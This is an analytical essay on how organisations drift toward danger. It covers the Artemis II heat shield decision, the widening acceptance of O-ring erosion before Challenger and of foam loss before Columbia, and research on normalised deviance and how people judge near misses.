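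NASA also analyzed what would happen if an entire block of Avcoat came off, which did not depend on predicting cracks. The analysis indicated that the composite structure underneath would hold and the crew would survive. *Artemis II's last test* (Krishna, 2026) reports that this persuaded Olivas. Steve Scotti, a NASA researcher who had advised the investigation, said that the structure had briefly withstood re-entry temperatures in tests, but that nobody had designed it as a backup.

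Camarda dismissed this "torch test" as a desperate last resort. He was right that a structure that happens to survive a test is a poor substitute for a sound heat shield, but NASA did not plan to rely on the structure. The test examined what would happen if the bound was wrong, which is the most important question when a bound is uncertain. It would have been more convincing if outsiders could have checked how many blocks the capsule could lose and how long the structure would last.

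The two men also gave different accounts of the review. Camarda said that the panel lacked the members and money to do its own analysis and tests, and that its leader had ruled out dissenting opinions. Olivas told Krishna that he could go anywhere, see anything and have independent tests done on his behalf. Perhaps both are partly right, because a review panel can have full access and still lack the budget to build its own model.

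Given what NASA knew before launch, the decision was defensible as an exception for one flight. NASA had a well-tested explanation of the mechanism, a restriction aimed at that mechanism, and some evidence about the worst case. The exception was also temporary, because later capsules would carry a more porous shield, and the four astronauts had followed the investigation and agreed to fly. The evidence about the worst case was the weakest part. An uncrewed flight on the new path would have provided a proper test, but NASA chose not to make one. Scotti, who supported the launch, called the risk moderate rather than low, which seems fairer than the "full confidence" Isaacman expressed in public.

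### What one safe return proves

Artemis II landed safely in the Pacific on 10 April 2026. Its commander, Reid Wiseman, told reporters he had noticed perhaps two moments of slight char loss on the way down, but cautioned that detailed analysis was still to come (AP, *Artemis II astronauts praise their moonship’s performance, especially the heat shield*, 2026). Later that year, NASA reported that engineers had found nine spots of char loss on the main face of the heat shield, compared with 103 on Artemis I. They were still taking samples and comparing laser scans of the worn surface with their predictions.

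The safe landing is very weak evidence about the risk, because even critics' estimates made a safe return likely. Scientific American's *NASA’s Artemis II moon mission engulfed by debate* reports that Ed Pope, a heat-shield engineer who criticised the decision, had expected the mission to succeed but put the chance of a heat-shield failure between one in five and one in 50. On his figures, a safe return was between 80 and 98 per cent likely. Camarda had compared the plan to "playing Russian roulette", according to Gioino (2026), in *‘It’s 13 minutes of things that have to go right’*, and a player of that game survives the first turn five times in six.

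By the rule of three, NASA would need about 150 safe returns in a row to bring the upper bound on the risk down to one in 50. Suppose an observer thought before launch that the risk was equally likely to be one in five or one in 1,000. After the safe landing, the observer should still see a 44 per cent chance that the risk is one in five.

The inspection is much better evidence than the landing because it tested a prediction. Before re-entry, Orion's programme manager said the shield would probably lose some char, but much less than on Artemis I. Losses fell by a factor of about eleven, even though this shield should have been more prone to cracking. The result also counts against Camarda's claim that the new path would do little. If the new path had prevented only the losses after the first burst of heating, and pieces of all sizes had followed the pattern he described, the shield should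 have had more than 40 spots of char loss.

However, the inspection doesn't show how close the shield would come to failure under worse conditions, or whether the crack model would work on a different trajectory. Camarda had thought that the crew would probably return safely, but he worried that NASA would treat a safe flight as proof that it makes such decisions well. Olivas, who supported the launch, agreed that organisations sometimes mistake luck for skill.

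The evidence also applies to a shield that NASA does not intend to use again. The next capsule, for Artemis III, has the more porous Avcoat, but that mission will stay in Earth orbit and re-enter more slowly than a capsule returning from the Moon. Unless NASA adds another test, the new material will first return from the Moon on Artemis IV, the crewed landing mission planned for 2028.

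## How acceptance widened before Challenger and Columbia

Camarda feared that NASA would treat a safe flight as proof of good judgement, as it had before the Challenger and Columbia accidents. In both cases, a part repeatedly behaved in a way its designers had ruled out, shuttles kept returning safely, and managers widened the range of behaviour they would accept.

Each of the space shuttle's two boosters was a stack of steel segments filled with solid fuel, and two rubber rings called O-rings sealed each joint. A layer of putty was supposed to protect the rings from the burning fuel. If hot gas got past both rings, it could burn through the steel. On 28 January 1986, gas leaked past the O-rings in a joint of Challenger's right booster, and the shuttle broke apart 73 seconds into its flight, killing all seven people on board.

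### From no contact to a permitted depth

The first limit on O-ring damage was effectively zero. The Rogers Commission, the presidential inquiry into the Challenger accident, reported in *An Accident Rooted in History* (1986) that neither NASA nor Morton Thiokol, which built the boosters, expected hot gas to touch the rings.

A test in 1977, before the shuttle first flew, cast doubt on the design of the booster joint. Engineers filled a booster case with water at about one and a half times its working pressure. Thiokol had calculated that pressure would close the joint and squeeze the O-rings tighter, but the joint opened by as much as 0.052 inches at the primary O-ring, the one nearer the fuel. Thiokol did not think this would cause significant problems and planned no further tests of it.

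Leon Ray, an engineer at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters, reported that leaving the design unchanged was unacceptable. In 1978 and 1979 he drafted two memos, which his branch chief signed. In the first, he warned of "hot gas leaks and resulting catastrophic failure". The Commission found no reply to either memo, but NASA adopted larger O-rings and thicker shims, the thin metal strips that tighten a joint. In 1980 it declared the safety margins adequate. It had accepted a joint that opened under pressure because it believed the rings could still fill the gap.

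On the shuttle's second flight, in November 1981, hot gas eroded an O-ring to a depth of 0.053 inches in a field joint, one of the joints that workers assembled at the launch site. Nobody ever found deeper erosion on a primary O-ring from a field joint. Managers did not report the erosion at the top-level review before the next flight, and Marshall did not enter it in its problem-tracking system. Thiokol suspected holes in the putty but did not begin tests until mid-1982, after the third flight.

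In 1980, NASA classified the joint as having a working backup seal, the secondary O-ring, although it acknowledged in the same document that nobody could verify this once the booster reached about 40 per cent of its maximum pressure. The secondary O-ring could lose contact with the metal when the joint opened. After more tests, Marshall reclassified the joint in December 1982 as one where a single failure could destroy the shuttle and its crew.

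NASA's rules required a system like this to survive a single failure, so the programme needed a waiver, which it obtained on 28 March 1983, a week before the next launch. Two managers told the Commission that NASA had approved the waiver so that the flight could go ahead, but the official who signed it denied this.

The written case for flying on one seal relied partly on the Air Force's Titan rocket, which had a good record with one O-ring per joint. But Titan's insulation fitted tightly across the joint and kept much of the gas away from the ring, whereas the shuttle had only putty there. Several managers who had formally accepted flight on one seal also still assumed that most flights would have two, because they believed the shuttle's backup ring would work unless a joint's parts fitted together unusually badly.

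In February 1984 mission 41-B came back with erosion in two joints, and this time Thiokol filed a problem report. Thiokol calculated that hot gas could erode an O-ring by at most 0.090 inches. A laboratory test showed that a ring with 0.095 inches missing could still seal at 3,000 pounds per square inch. Marshall concluded that the problem need not delay future launches. Acceptable erosion had gone from zero to 0.090 inches, about 5 per cent less than the depth that had passed the test.

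NASA's checks were probably making the damage more common. Technicians tested each pair of O-rings by pumping air between them, but the putty could hold the pressure and hide a faulty ring. They raised the test pressure to prevent this, which blew holes in the putty, and the holes later focused hot gas into jets. As the test pressure on the joint between the booster and its nozzle rose from 50 to 100 and then 200 pounds per square inch, the share of flights with damage there rose from 12 to 56 and then 88 per cent.

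Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project at Marshall, agreed in testimony that the test could cause what was then the main problem. Continuing the test made some sense, because a ring with a shallow burn was probably safer than one that had never sealed. But the programme was deliberately accepting more of the damage its design was meant to prevent.

In April 1984, NASA headquarters asked for a formal review of the seals. Thiokol produced a plan the following month but did not deliver its final answer until August 1985, and the shuttle flew nine times in between.

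### The warnings of 1985

Mission 51-C took off on 24 January 1985 with its joints at 53°F (12°C), the coldest launch up to then. Gas got past the primary O-rings in two field joints and left black soot in the grease behind them. Heat also reached a secondary O-ring for the first time.

The soot pointed to a more dangerous kind of damage. On some earlier flights, a jet of gas had burned into a ring that had already sealed the joint. On 51-C, gas had rushed past rings before they sealed, which erodes rubber much faster. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer, described a race between the ring moving into place and the gas destroying it. The calculated maximum erosion of 0.090 inches applied only to a ring that had sealed.

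Thiokol told Marshall that cold made such leaks more likely, but added that the flight had followed the worst temperature change in Florida's history. It said the condition was "not desirable but is acceptable". By the top-level review, an 18-page briefing had been cut to one chart that did not mention temperature. The chart listed redundancy among the reasons to fly, more than two years after NASA had formally stopped relying on that redundancy.

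Thiokol then tested how quickly an O-ring springs back when the metal around it moves away. At 100°F the ring stayed in contact with the metal. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it had not regained contact after ten minutes. A booster's joints open within about the first 0.6 seconds after ignition, so a ring that took two seconds to spring back would be too late. The test simulated the secondary ring's role as a backup and did not by itself show that a primary ring would fail.

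The next major warning came from a nozzle joint on mission 51-B, which flew in April 1985. When workers took the joint apart in June, they found that its primary O-ring had never sealed and had eroded by 0.171 inches, nearly twice the supposed maximum. The secondary ring had eroded by 0.032 inches but held.

Mulloy explained that the prediction assumed a ring that sealed, and said the leak check had missed the faulty ring because its pressure was too low. Marshall proposed raising the pressure for nozzle joints. Sally Ride, an astronaut on the Commission, suggested to him that if the analysis had failed for the nozzle joint, the similar analysis for field joints was also suspect. Mulloy may well have been right about that ring, but his explanation left the limit with little value, because the worst danger was that a ring would not seal.

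In July, Mulloy placed a launch constraint on the problem. Under Marshall's rules, the problem then had to be corrected, or there had to be sufficient reason to conclude it would not occur on the next flight. He waived the constraint for six flights in a row. He told the Commission that the question at each review was whether the latest damage was within "our experience base" and whether earlier analysis still held. By this standard, a bad result could make the next one easier to accept, because the first had become part of the experience.

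Some of Thiokol's engineers had stopped accepting the risk. On 31 July Boisjoly warned the company's vice president of engineering that a repeat of the 51-B failure in a field joint could kill people. He called it a "jump ball" whether the joint would hold. But on 19 August, Thiokol and Marshall managers told NASA headquarters that it was safe to keep flying, though they recommended faster work on a fix. The Rogers Commission later concluded that the history they presented was detailed enough to require corrective action before the next flight.

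In December Marshall asked Thiokol to close long-open problem reports. A Thiokol engineer, Brian Russell, listed 17 reasons for closing the O-ring reports while his colleagues were still working on the problem. He told the Commission he did it "because I was asked to do it". Mulloy said he had rejected Thiokol's request, but staff mistakenly marked the problem as closed on 23 January 1986, five days before Challenger's launch. The Commission reported in *The Contributing Cause of The Accident* that it found no mention of O-rings in several inches of readiness papers for the flight.

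### Feynman's objection to the "safety factor"

NASA officials argued that the O-ring erosion left plenty of margin. On mission 51-C, it had gone about a third of the way to the centre of a ring, while a ring in an experiment had failed only when engineers cut it all the way to the centre. The officials called this a safety factor of three.

In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the Commission's report, the physicist Richard Feynman called this a strange use of the term "safety factor". Engineers might design a bridge to carry three times its expected load to allow for heavier loads and flaws in the material. If the expected load then cracks a beam a third of the way through, the design has failed. In Feynman's view, the bridge has no safety factor at all, even though it is still standing.

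A safety factor normally compares the load that would break something with the load its designers expect. The designers had expected no erosion, so the officials compared the damage that would cause failure with the damage on a previous flight. This shows how much worse the damage would have to get to cause failure, but engineers can't know that it won't get that bad unless they understand what causes it.

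The safety factor depended on which figures managers chose. Mulloy told the Commission that an O-ring could lose 0.125 inches and still seal, and that the worst erosion in a field joint had been 0.053 inches, a factor of about 2.4. The 1984 argument had compared a tested depth of 0.095 inches with a predicted maximum of 0.090 inches, a factor of less than 1.1. The nozzle O-ring on flight 51-B had eroded more deeply than either test covered.

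Feynman also examined the model behind the predictions. Its formula for how much rubber the gas would remove came from a curve fitted to data on a similar material, and some data points were twice as high as the curve. If erosion in a booster varied as much, a predicted 0.090 inches could be 0.180. The strength of the gas jets depended on holes in the putty that nobody could predict.

Some damaged parts are still safe to use. Feynman mentioned that the FAA was considering rules that would allow for the time a crack in a turbine blade takes to grow, provided the manufacturer had tested the materials thoroughly and stayed within known models and experience. The shuttle's main engines met none of these conditions.

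The engine limits had loosened too. At first, two sample engines had to run without failure for twice the time NASA wanted to certify. When blades in one of the fuel pumps cracked, NASA set the limit at 1,375 seconds, a running time at which it had already found cracks. It then counted only a completely broken blade as a failure, which turned cracking into a maintenance problem. Feynman conceded that this might be justified, but asked how well anyone knew that a crack would always grow slowly enough.

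### What the temperature record showed

The joints were forecast to be at about 31°F (−1°C) for Challenger's launch. The evening before, Thiokol's engineers recommended waiting until it was at least 53°F, the temperature of the coldest earlier launch. Thiokol's managers reversed the recommendation after a private discussion, although the engineers still objected.

During the teleconference, managers looked for a temperature pattern among flights with damaged O-rings. Cherry's *'Challenger'*, a University of Waterloo teaching sheet, reproduces a plot of those seven flights, which took place at 53, 57, 58, 63, 70, 70 and 75°F. The flights at each end of the range had the most damage, so the points form a rough U and temperature seems to make little difference.

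The plot left out every flight without damage. Simonoff (1999) lists 23 earlier flights, including 16 with undamaged field joints. Across all 23, every flight below 66°F had field-joint damage, and most flights at 66°F or above had none.

| Flights with field-joint damage | 63°F or colder | 66°F or warmer |
|---|---|---|
| All flights with boosters available for inspection | 4 of 4 | 3 of 19 |
| Flights after the leak-check pressure for field joints rose to 200 pounds per square inch | 4 of 4 | 2 of 11 |

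The Rogers Commission counted 20 warm flights, but its own data show that one of those flights lost its boosters at sea, so nobody could inspect them.

If temperature had made no difference, the seven damaged flights would be a random selection from the 23. There are 8,855 ways to choose four flights from the 23 and 35 ways to choose four from the seven damaged ones, so the chance that the four coldest would all have damage is 35/8,855, or about one in 250.

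The higher leak-check pressure could also explain the pattern, because all four cold flights took place after NASA raised it. But the pattern remains among the 15 flights after that change. Six of them had damage, and if damage were unrelated to temperature, the chance that those six would include the four coldest is 15/1,365, or one in 91. Both figures overstate the evidence somewhat, because the dividing line between cold and warm was chosen after the results were known.

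There were reasons at the time to doubt the pattern linking cold to O-ring damage. The deepest field-joint erosion had occurred at 70°F, and nozzle joints were often damaged in warm weather. Three booster motors also had no O-ring damage after ground firings at 40 to 49°F. However, those motors were fired horizontally, and NASA did not require test motors to match the flight configuration. Thiokol's resilience tests showed a physical reason for cold to matter, which makes the pattern much harder to dismiss as chance.

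In 1989 the statisticians Siddhartha Dalal, Edward Fowlkes and Bruce Hoadley estimated from earlier flights the risk Challenger had faced. They used logistic regression to model how the probability of O-ring damage changed with temperature, then assessed the risk that such damage would lead to catastrophe. They put the probability of a catastrophic field-joint failure at 31°F at 13 per cent or more. If the launch had waited until the joints reached 60°F, the probability would have been at least about 2 per cent.

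The estimate for 31°F is uncertain because it extrapolates 22 degrees below the coldest flight in the data. But the managers proposing to launch had the same gap in their evidence and no estimate. The figure for 60°F is also alarming because it suggests that the joint was dangerous even in mild weather, and that a minimum launch temperature would have reduced the risk without making the design safe.

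If the true risk was close to 13 per cent, Challenger was likely to survive the launch. Had it survived, managers could have added a flight at 31°F to their experience base and cited it before the next cold-weather launch.

NASA was poorly prepared to use such an estimate. Feynman found that working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at roughly one in 100 per flight, while managers put it at one in 100,000. Will Willoughby, NASA's former head of reliability, said that "statistics don't count for anything", according to IEEE Spectrum's *The Challenger Disaster* (1989).

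### Vaughan's explanation

Diane Vaughan's theory of the normalisation of deviance tries to explain why intelligent people kept accepting the damage. In her 1996 book, *The Challenger Launch Decision*, she described a repeating cycle:

1. Engineers see a signal of possible danger.
2. They officially acknowledge that the risk may have increased.
3. They review the evidence.
4. They officially accept the risk.
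5. The shuttle launches.

In February 1984, for example, Thiokol found the erosion from mission 41-B and filed a problem report. After Thiokol presented its calculation and laboratory test, the top-level review accepted the risk on 30 March. The next shuttle took off a week later and returned with more heat damage. In February 1985, after the much worse damage on 51-C, managers cited the March 1984 acceptance as part of their case for continuing.

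Vaughan gives three connected causes. One is the culture of the work group, which shaped how its members read the evidence. Warnings were often mixed, because a flight with damage was followed by cleaner ones that seemed to confirm a repair. Some were weak, because the circumstances looked too unusual to recur. Others became routine. The O-ring record fits this description well. After the damage of 1981, the next six sets of boosters that NASA inspected had no field-joint damage. Thiokol attributed the soot of January 1985 partly to freak weather. The nozzle joints on eight of nine flights that year showed damage or signs of heat.

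Another cause was pressure to produce. NASA needed to keep to its launch schedule to retain support from Congress, and Vaughan found that managers had come to weigh cost and deadlines alongside technical questions. They stopped flights for obvious threats, such as a cracked fuel duct in a main engine, but were less willing to stop for an ambiguous problem that the shuttle seemed to tolerate.

Her last cause, *structural secrecy*, is the way an organisation's structure can hide how serious a problem is even when nobody is trying to conceal it. Senior reviewers relied on the project team for both the data and the interpretation. Each level condensed what it received, as happened with the 18-page briefing after 51-C. NASA had four tiers of review before a launch, but the later tiers mostly confirmed the project team's judgement.

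### Did NASA follow its own rules?

Vaughan and the Rogers Commission agreed on many of the facts but interpreted them differently. The Commission called the decision to launch Challenger flawed and said the people who made it would probably have waited if they had known everything Thiokol and Marshall knew. It criticised managers for keeping problems to themselves and found that NASA and Thiokol had accepted growing risk "apparently because they 'got away with it last time'".

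Vaughan thinks this blames individuals too much. She found that NASA's staff believed they had followed all the rules and so had done everything possible to make the flight safe. If so, replacing careless managers with conscientious ones would not solve the problem. Events after Challenger support this point. The managers who had made the decisions were transferred or retired early, and NASA rewrote many of its procedures, yet a similar pattern developed with the foam.

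The record does not support a strong version of Vaughan's claim that people followed the rules. NASA's procedures required Marshall to tell the shuttle programme's managers about launch constraints, and it did not tell them about this one. Marshall also left the 1981 erosion out of its tracking system. But Mulloy waived the constraint through an established process, and he believed that the flight reviews had properly considered the problem. Vaughan's finding is more convincing about what people believed than about whether they complied.

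She also says that everyone at NASA knew about the O-ring problem and differed only in how they judged the risk. That seems too broad. Headquarters had received a detailed briefing on erosion, but the head of the shuttle programme knew nothing about the concerns over cold. NASA's chief engineer told the Commission that he would have insisted on a redesign in 1982 if he had known the joint had lost its backup seal.

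The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in the 1999 edition of *Normal Accidents* that Vaughan gave too much weight to culture and too little to power. The events of 1985 lend him some support. Boisjoly no longer regarded the damage as normal, and his colleague Robert Ebeling thought Thiokol should stop shipping motors, but other people had the authority to keep flying. Vaughan herself criticises the Commission for overlooking the power that managers had over engineers. Her theory probably explains the years of gradual acceptance better than the night before the launch, when engineers objected and managers overruled them.

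Both of Vaughan's cases ended in accidents. Anomalies were common on the shuttle, and most of those that managers accepted never destroyed a vehicle. Her theory explains how people stopped seeing the O-rings and the foam as dangerous, but an engineer cannot use it alone to identify which other accepted anomalies will be fatal.

### Foam becomes a maintenance problem

NASA managers came to accept more foam loss mainly by changing how they described it. They never set a limit on how large a piece of foam could safely come off the tank, whereas Thiokol had at least named a maximum depth of erosion for the O-rings and tested a damaged ring.

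NASA had a serious warning in December 1988, when debris from the nose of a booster struck the orbiter Atlantis, made 707 marks in its heat shield and knocked off a whole tile. Mission controllers had the crew inspect the damage with a camera on the shuttle's robotic arm. A thick aluminium plate happened to lie under the missing tile, and the commander, Robert Gibson, later said that heat might otherwise have burned through.

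The investigators of that flight urged NASA to look for ways to remove sources of debris or limit the harm it could do. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that managers instead increasingly treated debris as a matter of repairing tiles between flights. In 1990 they first called foam damage a "turnaround" issue, one affecting how quickly an orbiter could fly again. In March 1992, for the first time, they launched a mission before resolving the foam anomaly from the previous one. After two flights in 1993 they closed foam anomalies partly because the debris was "in-family".

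A flight in November 1997 briefly reversed this trend. Columbia returned with 308 hits, 109 of them more than an inch across, and NASA classed the damage as out of family. The tank project thinned some of the foam, drilled vent holes in it, and tested the changes over nine missions. After the next mission, managers closed the anomaly because foam loss had fallen to an "acceptable level".

The Board pointed out that these repairs had only returned foam loss to its earlier level. That level still broke the original rule against debris. Managers were now comparing each flight with a typical earlier flight, so they counted a return to the usual amount of damage as success.

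NASA also had an incomplete count of the most worrying foam losses, those from the left bipod ramp. Nobody noticed two of the seven known losses, in October 1992 and March 1994, until the Columbia Accident Investigation Board had NASA review its images after the Columbia accident. NASA's offices had also not settled their disagreement over whether the June 1992 loss was an accepted risk or not a safety issue.

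### The decision after STS-112

During the launch of STS-112 on 7 October 2002, the left ramp lost another piece of foam, about 4 by 5 by 12 inches. The foam hit a ring that attached one of the boosters to the tank and left a gouge about 4 inches wide and 3 inches deep. The group that reviewed launch photographs recommended declaring an In-Flight Anomaly, as managers had done after every other ramp loss they knew about.

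The programme's managers decided against it. They assigned the tank project to find the cause and propose a correction by 5 December, although the next shuttle, STS-113, was due to launch on 10 November. They later moved the deadline to after the planned return of Columbia's mission, STS-107, so two crews would fly before the answer was due.

The tank project presented its flight rationale on 31 October. It argued that foam had never caused dangerous damage in 112 flights, that the ramp's design and manufacture had not changed for many flights, and that experienced workers had applied the foam. The Board found that the design had changed. Experienced workers had also made the ramps that shed foam, so their skill was no reason to expect a better result. The project also stated in its slides that the chance of losing foam was no higher or lower than before, but foam had already been lost at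 that level of risk.

NASA's headquarters safety office estimated a 99 per cent chance that the ramp would not lose foam on the next flight. The office used losses from 61 flights and treated the left and right ramps as equally likely to shed foam, although nobody had ever seen foam come off the right one. It left out three earlier losses and made no allowance for flights without pictures.

The Board later put the rate at about one loss in ten flights, which gives a 19 per cent chance (1 − 0.9²) of at least one loss in the two flights before the deadline. The safety office's figure gives about 2 per cent. Two of the losses counted in the Board's figure were still unknown in 2002, but the office could have avoided its other errors with the information it had.

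Participants in the review questioned the rationale and agreed to call foam an accepted risk instead of saying it posed no safety issue. The new label was more honest, but it did not lead to a repair or a new analysis of the hazard. Several managers later said that accepting the rationale had been a serious error.

The schedule appears to have influenced managers. NASA had promised to launch a section of the International Space Station called Node 2 by 19 February 2004, which required ten shuttle flights in less than 16 months. Headquarters sent managers a screensaver that counted down to the date. A long delay to STS-113 would have threatened that target and kept the station's crew in orbit beyond their 180-day limit. Senior managers denied that there was undue pressure, but the Board thought the evidence supported the employees who said there was.

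The October foam loss had been recorded as an open "action" rather than an official anomaly, and this affected the next review too. Programme rules did not require managers to discuss open actions, so the review papers for STS-107 did not mention the loss. Columbia launched on 16 January 2003, and a piece of foam from the left ramp hit its wing. The managers had recently approved a rationale for tolerating such losses, and they considered this strike a maintenance concern too. They declined to request pictures of the damage from orbit. Columbia broke up during re-entry on 1 February, killing its crew of seven.

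A rule against flying outside past experience would have kept Challenger on the ground, since no shuttle had launched with its joints anywhere near 31°F. The same rule would not have stopped Columbia, because the left ramp had lost foam at least six times before, sometimes in larger pieces than in October 2002, and the shuttle had returned safely each time.

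## Telling justified revision from drift

When the FAA approved longer ETOPS diversions and NASA's managers accepted more O-ring erosion, both relied partly on flights that had gone well. A reviewer in 1985 could not use the eventual outcomes, as we easily can now, to call the first decision learning and the second *drift*, meaning gradual movement of practice towards danger through steps that each look reasonable.

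An improving safety statistic can be consistent with either justified revision or drift. *A qualitative systematic review on the application of the normalization of deviance* (Sedlar, Irwin and colleagues, 2023) describes a study that counted the anomalies reported on shuttle missions before each of the two disasters. The number fell over time, which could mean that the programme was fixing its problems, but the study's researchers thought it more likely that staff had stopped reporting anomalies they had grown used to. To find out, investigators would have to separate the old anomalies that engineers had repaired from those that managers had merely reclassified.

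### Where the theories look for danger

The Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen gave the best-known general account of drift in 1997. He pictured an organisation working inside three boundaries, beyond which it goes bankrupt, its staff have more work than they can do, or it has an accident. Managers cut costs to stay clear of bankruptcy, and workers save effort to keep their workload manageable. Both pressures tend to move the organisation towards the accident boundary, which is also the hardest to see. In a plant with several layers of protection, a worker can disable one and notice no difference.

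Scott Snook's *Friendly Fire* (2000) uses the term *practical drift* for the slow separation of local practice from written procedure. Each unit adapts the rules to its own work but assumes that everyone else still follows them. Snook studied a 1994 incident in which American fighters shot down two American helicopters over northern Iraq, killing 26 people. Inside the no-fly zone, the helicopter crews had long used an identification code meant for flights outside it. This did no harm until fighter pilots checked for the code they expected aircraft in the zone to use.

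Sidney Dekker's *Drift into Failure* (2011) puts more weight on small steps. One of his main cases is Alaska Airlines Flight 261, which crashed off California in 2000 after a poorly lubricated screw mechanism in its tail wore out, killing 88 people. The manufacturer originally recommended lubricating the mechanism every 300 to 350 flight hours. By 1996 the airline had extended the interval in several steps to about 2,550 hours, under the regulator's oversight. Dekker argues that competent people doing normal work can produce such a sequence, so investigators who look for one bad decision may not find it.

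Charles Perrow's *Normal Accidents* (1984) offers a gloomier explanation. In some systems, parts interact in ways nobody foresees, and trouble spreads too fast to stop. Perrow thought such systems would occasionally have accidents however careful their staff were, and that extra safety devices could make matters worse by adding more interactions. Space Insider's *Navigating Organizational Pressures Could Reduce Future Spaceflight Accidents, Study Suggests* describes a review that tested this theory on NASA's four major human spaceflight accidents and found that only the Apollo 13 oxygen tank explosion fitted. The theory seems a poor match for Challenger and Columbia, where engineers had watched the fatal problem for years.

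Research on *high-reliability organisations* examined operations where a mistake could be disastrous but disasters were rare. In the 1980s Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts, Gene Rochlin and others at the University of California, Berkeley, studied aircraft carriers, air traffic control and nuclear power. They credited the safety record to habits such as constant training, rewarding people who reported their own errors, and letting the person who knew most take charge in an emergency. If they were right, an organisation can resist drift for decades.

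| Account | What a reviewer might see before an accident | Why the sign may mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Rasmussen | Limits and practice move mainly in the direction that saves money or effort | Justified changes also save money |
| Snook | The written limit stays the same while practice moves away from it | Some departures correct a bad rule |
| Dekker | Each step passes review, but the distance from the original limit keeps growing | The distance also grows when a technology improves |
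| Perrow | Possibly nothing | Nearly every complex system looks suspect |
| High-reliability research | Staff stop reporting small faults, or managers stop acting on them | An organisation with good habits may also have been lucky |

Researchers disagree most sharply over whether accidents give warning. Sedlar and colleagues contrast Perrow with Barry Turner, a British sociologist who argued that warning signs nearly always precede accidents and that people can act on them. If Perrow is right about a particular system, a reviewer could check every change to its limits and still not foresee an accident. Perrow and the Berkeley researchers also disagree about backups. He thought they added complexity, while the Berkeley researchers thought they helped explain the good record. Both can be right about different equipment. A second diesel generator adds few new interactions, whereas the F-16's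 unsynchronised computer channels added many.

The theories also differ on how to respond when people break rules. Practical drift seems to call for enforcing the procedure, whereas some healthcare researchers whom Sedlar and colleagues cite regard a departure as a sign that the procedure may be faulty. For example, nurses may skip a barcode scan because the scanner keeps failing and patients need their medicine on time. Stricter enforcement would not fix the scanner. Reviewers therefore need to find out whether the old rule was sound before they call a departure drift.

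### What people conclude from a near miss

Most of the drift theories assume that people read too much into a good outcome. Dillon and Tinsley (2008) tested this in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*. They defined a near miss as an event in which chance helped to avert failure. In their first study, students and NASA employees and contractors rated a project manager whose mission succeeded, failed or was a near miss. Ratings of the near-miss manager were similar to those of the successful manager, and both differed significantly from ratings of the manager who failed.

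Dillon and Tinsley next studied how people used such information. Participants ran a simulated Mars rover and decided each day whether to risk damaging its wheels. Students who took part received payoffs. Everyone saw the same failure data, but only one group also got a paragraph about earlier near misses. That group chose the riskier option more often and felt the risk was lower.

A person who becomes slightly less worried after surviving a hazard may be reasoning correctly, because surviving it is some evidence that the hazard is survivable. Dillon and Tinsley considered this explanation, but concluded that participants felt safer after a near miss without necessarily lowering the probability of failure they would have calculated.

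A near miss can also justify a higher estimate of the danger. Suppose engineers think a wing panel is equally likely to be strong, with a 1 per cent chance of breaking when debris hits it, or weak, with a 30 per cent chance. The chance that a hit breaks the panel is then 15.5 per cent. They also expect debris to hit the panel on one flight in 100. If debris hits the panel and it survives, the probability that the panel is weak falls to 0.7/(0.7 + 0.99), or 41 per cent, and the chance that the next hit breaks it falls to about 13 per cent.

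But the engineers have also learned that debris can hit the panel. If they now expect a strike on one flight in ten, the risk per flight rises roughly eightfold, from about 0.16 per cent to 1.3 per cent. A manager who considers only that the panel survived will become more confident after a strike that should cause alarm.

Professional knowledge does not seem to remove the effect. According to Newswise, later studies of flooding and hurricanes found it among risk experts as well as the general public. Dolan (2019) reports similar research suggesting that pilots might learn the wrong lessons from close calls because they judged decisions by their outcomes. However, these findings mostly concern judgements about described or simulated events. An engineering team with its own test results, and colleagues who will challenge its conclusions, may do better.

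How a near miss is described also affects how people respond to it. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012) found in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* that people became more complacent when they saw a near miss as a disaster that did not occur, and more cautious when they saw it as one that almost happened. The same booster joint could therefore reassure or alarm managers at a flight review. "The joint sealed" and "the first ring failed and the second held" can both be true, but the second description gives managers much more information about how close they came to an accident.

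### When organisations learn

Evidence from real operations suggests that organisations learn from near misses, but selectively. Georgetown University's *U.S. Airlines Learning from Accident Close Calls, But They Can Try Harder* describes a study of American airlines from 1990 to 2007 by Peter Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley. Airlines learned from near misses in recognised categories that people already knew had caused accidents. They learned less from events that were hard to classify or did not seem especially dangerous. This is a problem for operators of new technologies, whose most important near misses may belong to categories that have not yet caused an accident, as foam strikes on the leading edge of the Space Shuttle's wing did before 2003.

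In one month of data from equipment that tracked aircraft on the ground at four American airports, no aircraft collided on the taxiways, but some came within three seconds of a possible collision.

| Airport | Near-collisions | Aircraft interactions | Near-collisions per 100,000 interactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York JFK | 8 | 148,883 | 5.4 |
| Minneapolis-St Paul | 6 | 64,607 | 9.3 |
| Memphis | 5 | 16,433 | 30.4 |
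| Atlanta | 21 | 253,360 | 8.3 |

The university's release claims that near-collisions were 31 per cent more frequent at Atlanta than at Minneapolis, but its own counts give Atlanta a slightly lower rate. Memphis stands out more, because if all four airports had the same underlying rate, it would have five or more near-collisions in only about one month in 80. Even a real difference would not answer the researchers' question of whether frequent close encounters mean that an airport is dangerous or that its staff are skilled at moving aircraft close together. The counts would be more useful with a note of how each encounter ended, to separate conflicts that a controller saw early and resolved by stopping one aircraft from those in which two pilots missed each other by luck, without noticing.

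An organisation can learn only from the near misses it recognises. Madsen, Dillon and a NASA colleague studied anomalies on the agency's uncrewed missions from 1989 to 2010. They found that NASA recognised more near misses when its leaders stressed safety over other goals and emphasised the importance of the project (BYU News, *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies*, 2014). Jung (2021), in *Resilience vs. vulnerability*, found that radiation oncology staff did not treat or report all near misses equally. Reports may therefore fall after a change in management even if the machine has not improved. Reviewers can guard against this by comparing reports with data that staff do not control, such as automatic recordings.

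### What 33 studies can support

The review by Sedlar and colleagues is a useful guide to how much evidence lies behind the idea of normalised deviance. They searched four academic databases in February 2021 and found 147 papers after removing duplicates. They then excluded papers that were off the topic, did not concern safety in a high-risk industry, were unavailable, or gave too little detail. They also left out four that discussed only the shuttle disasters. This left 33, of which 14 concerned healthcare. (The published account has small arithmetical errors. It gives 106 papers remaining after the first exclusions, for example, when its own figures leave 116.)

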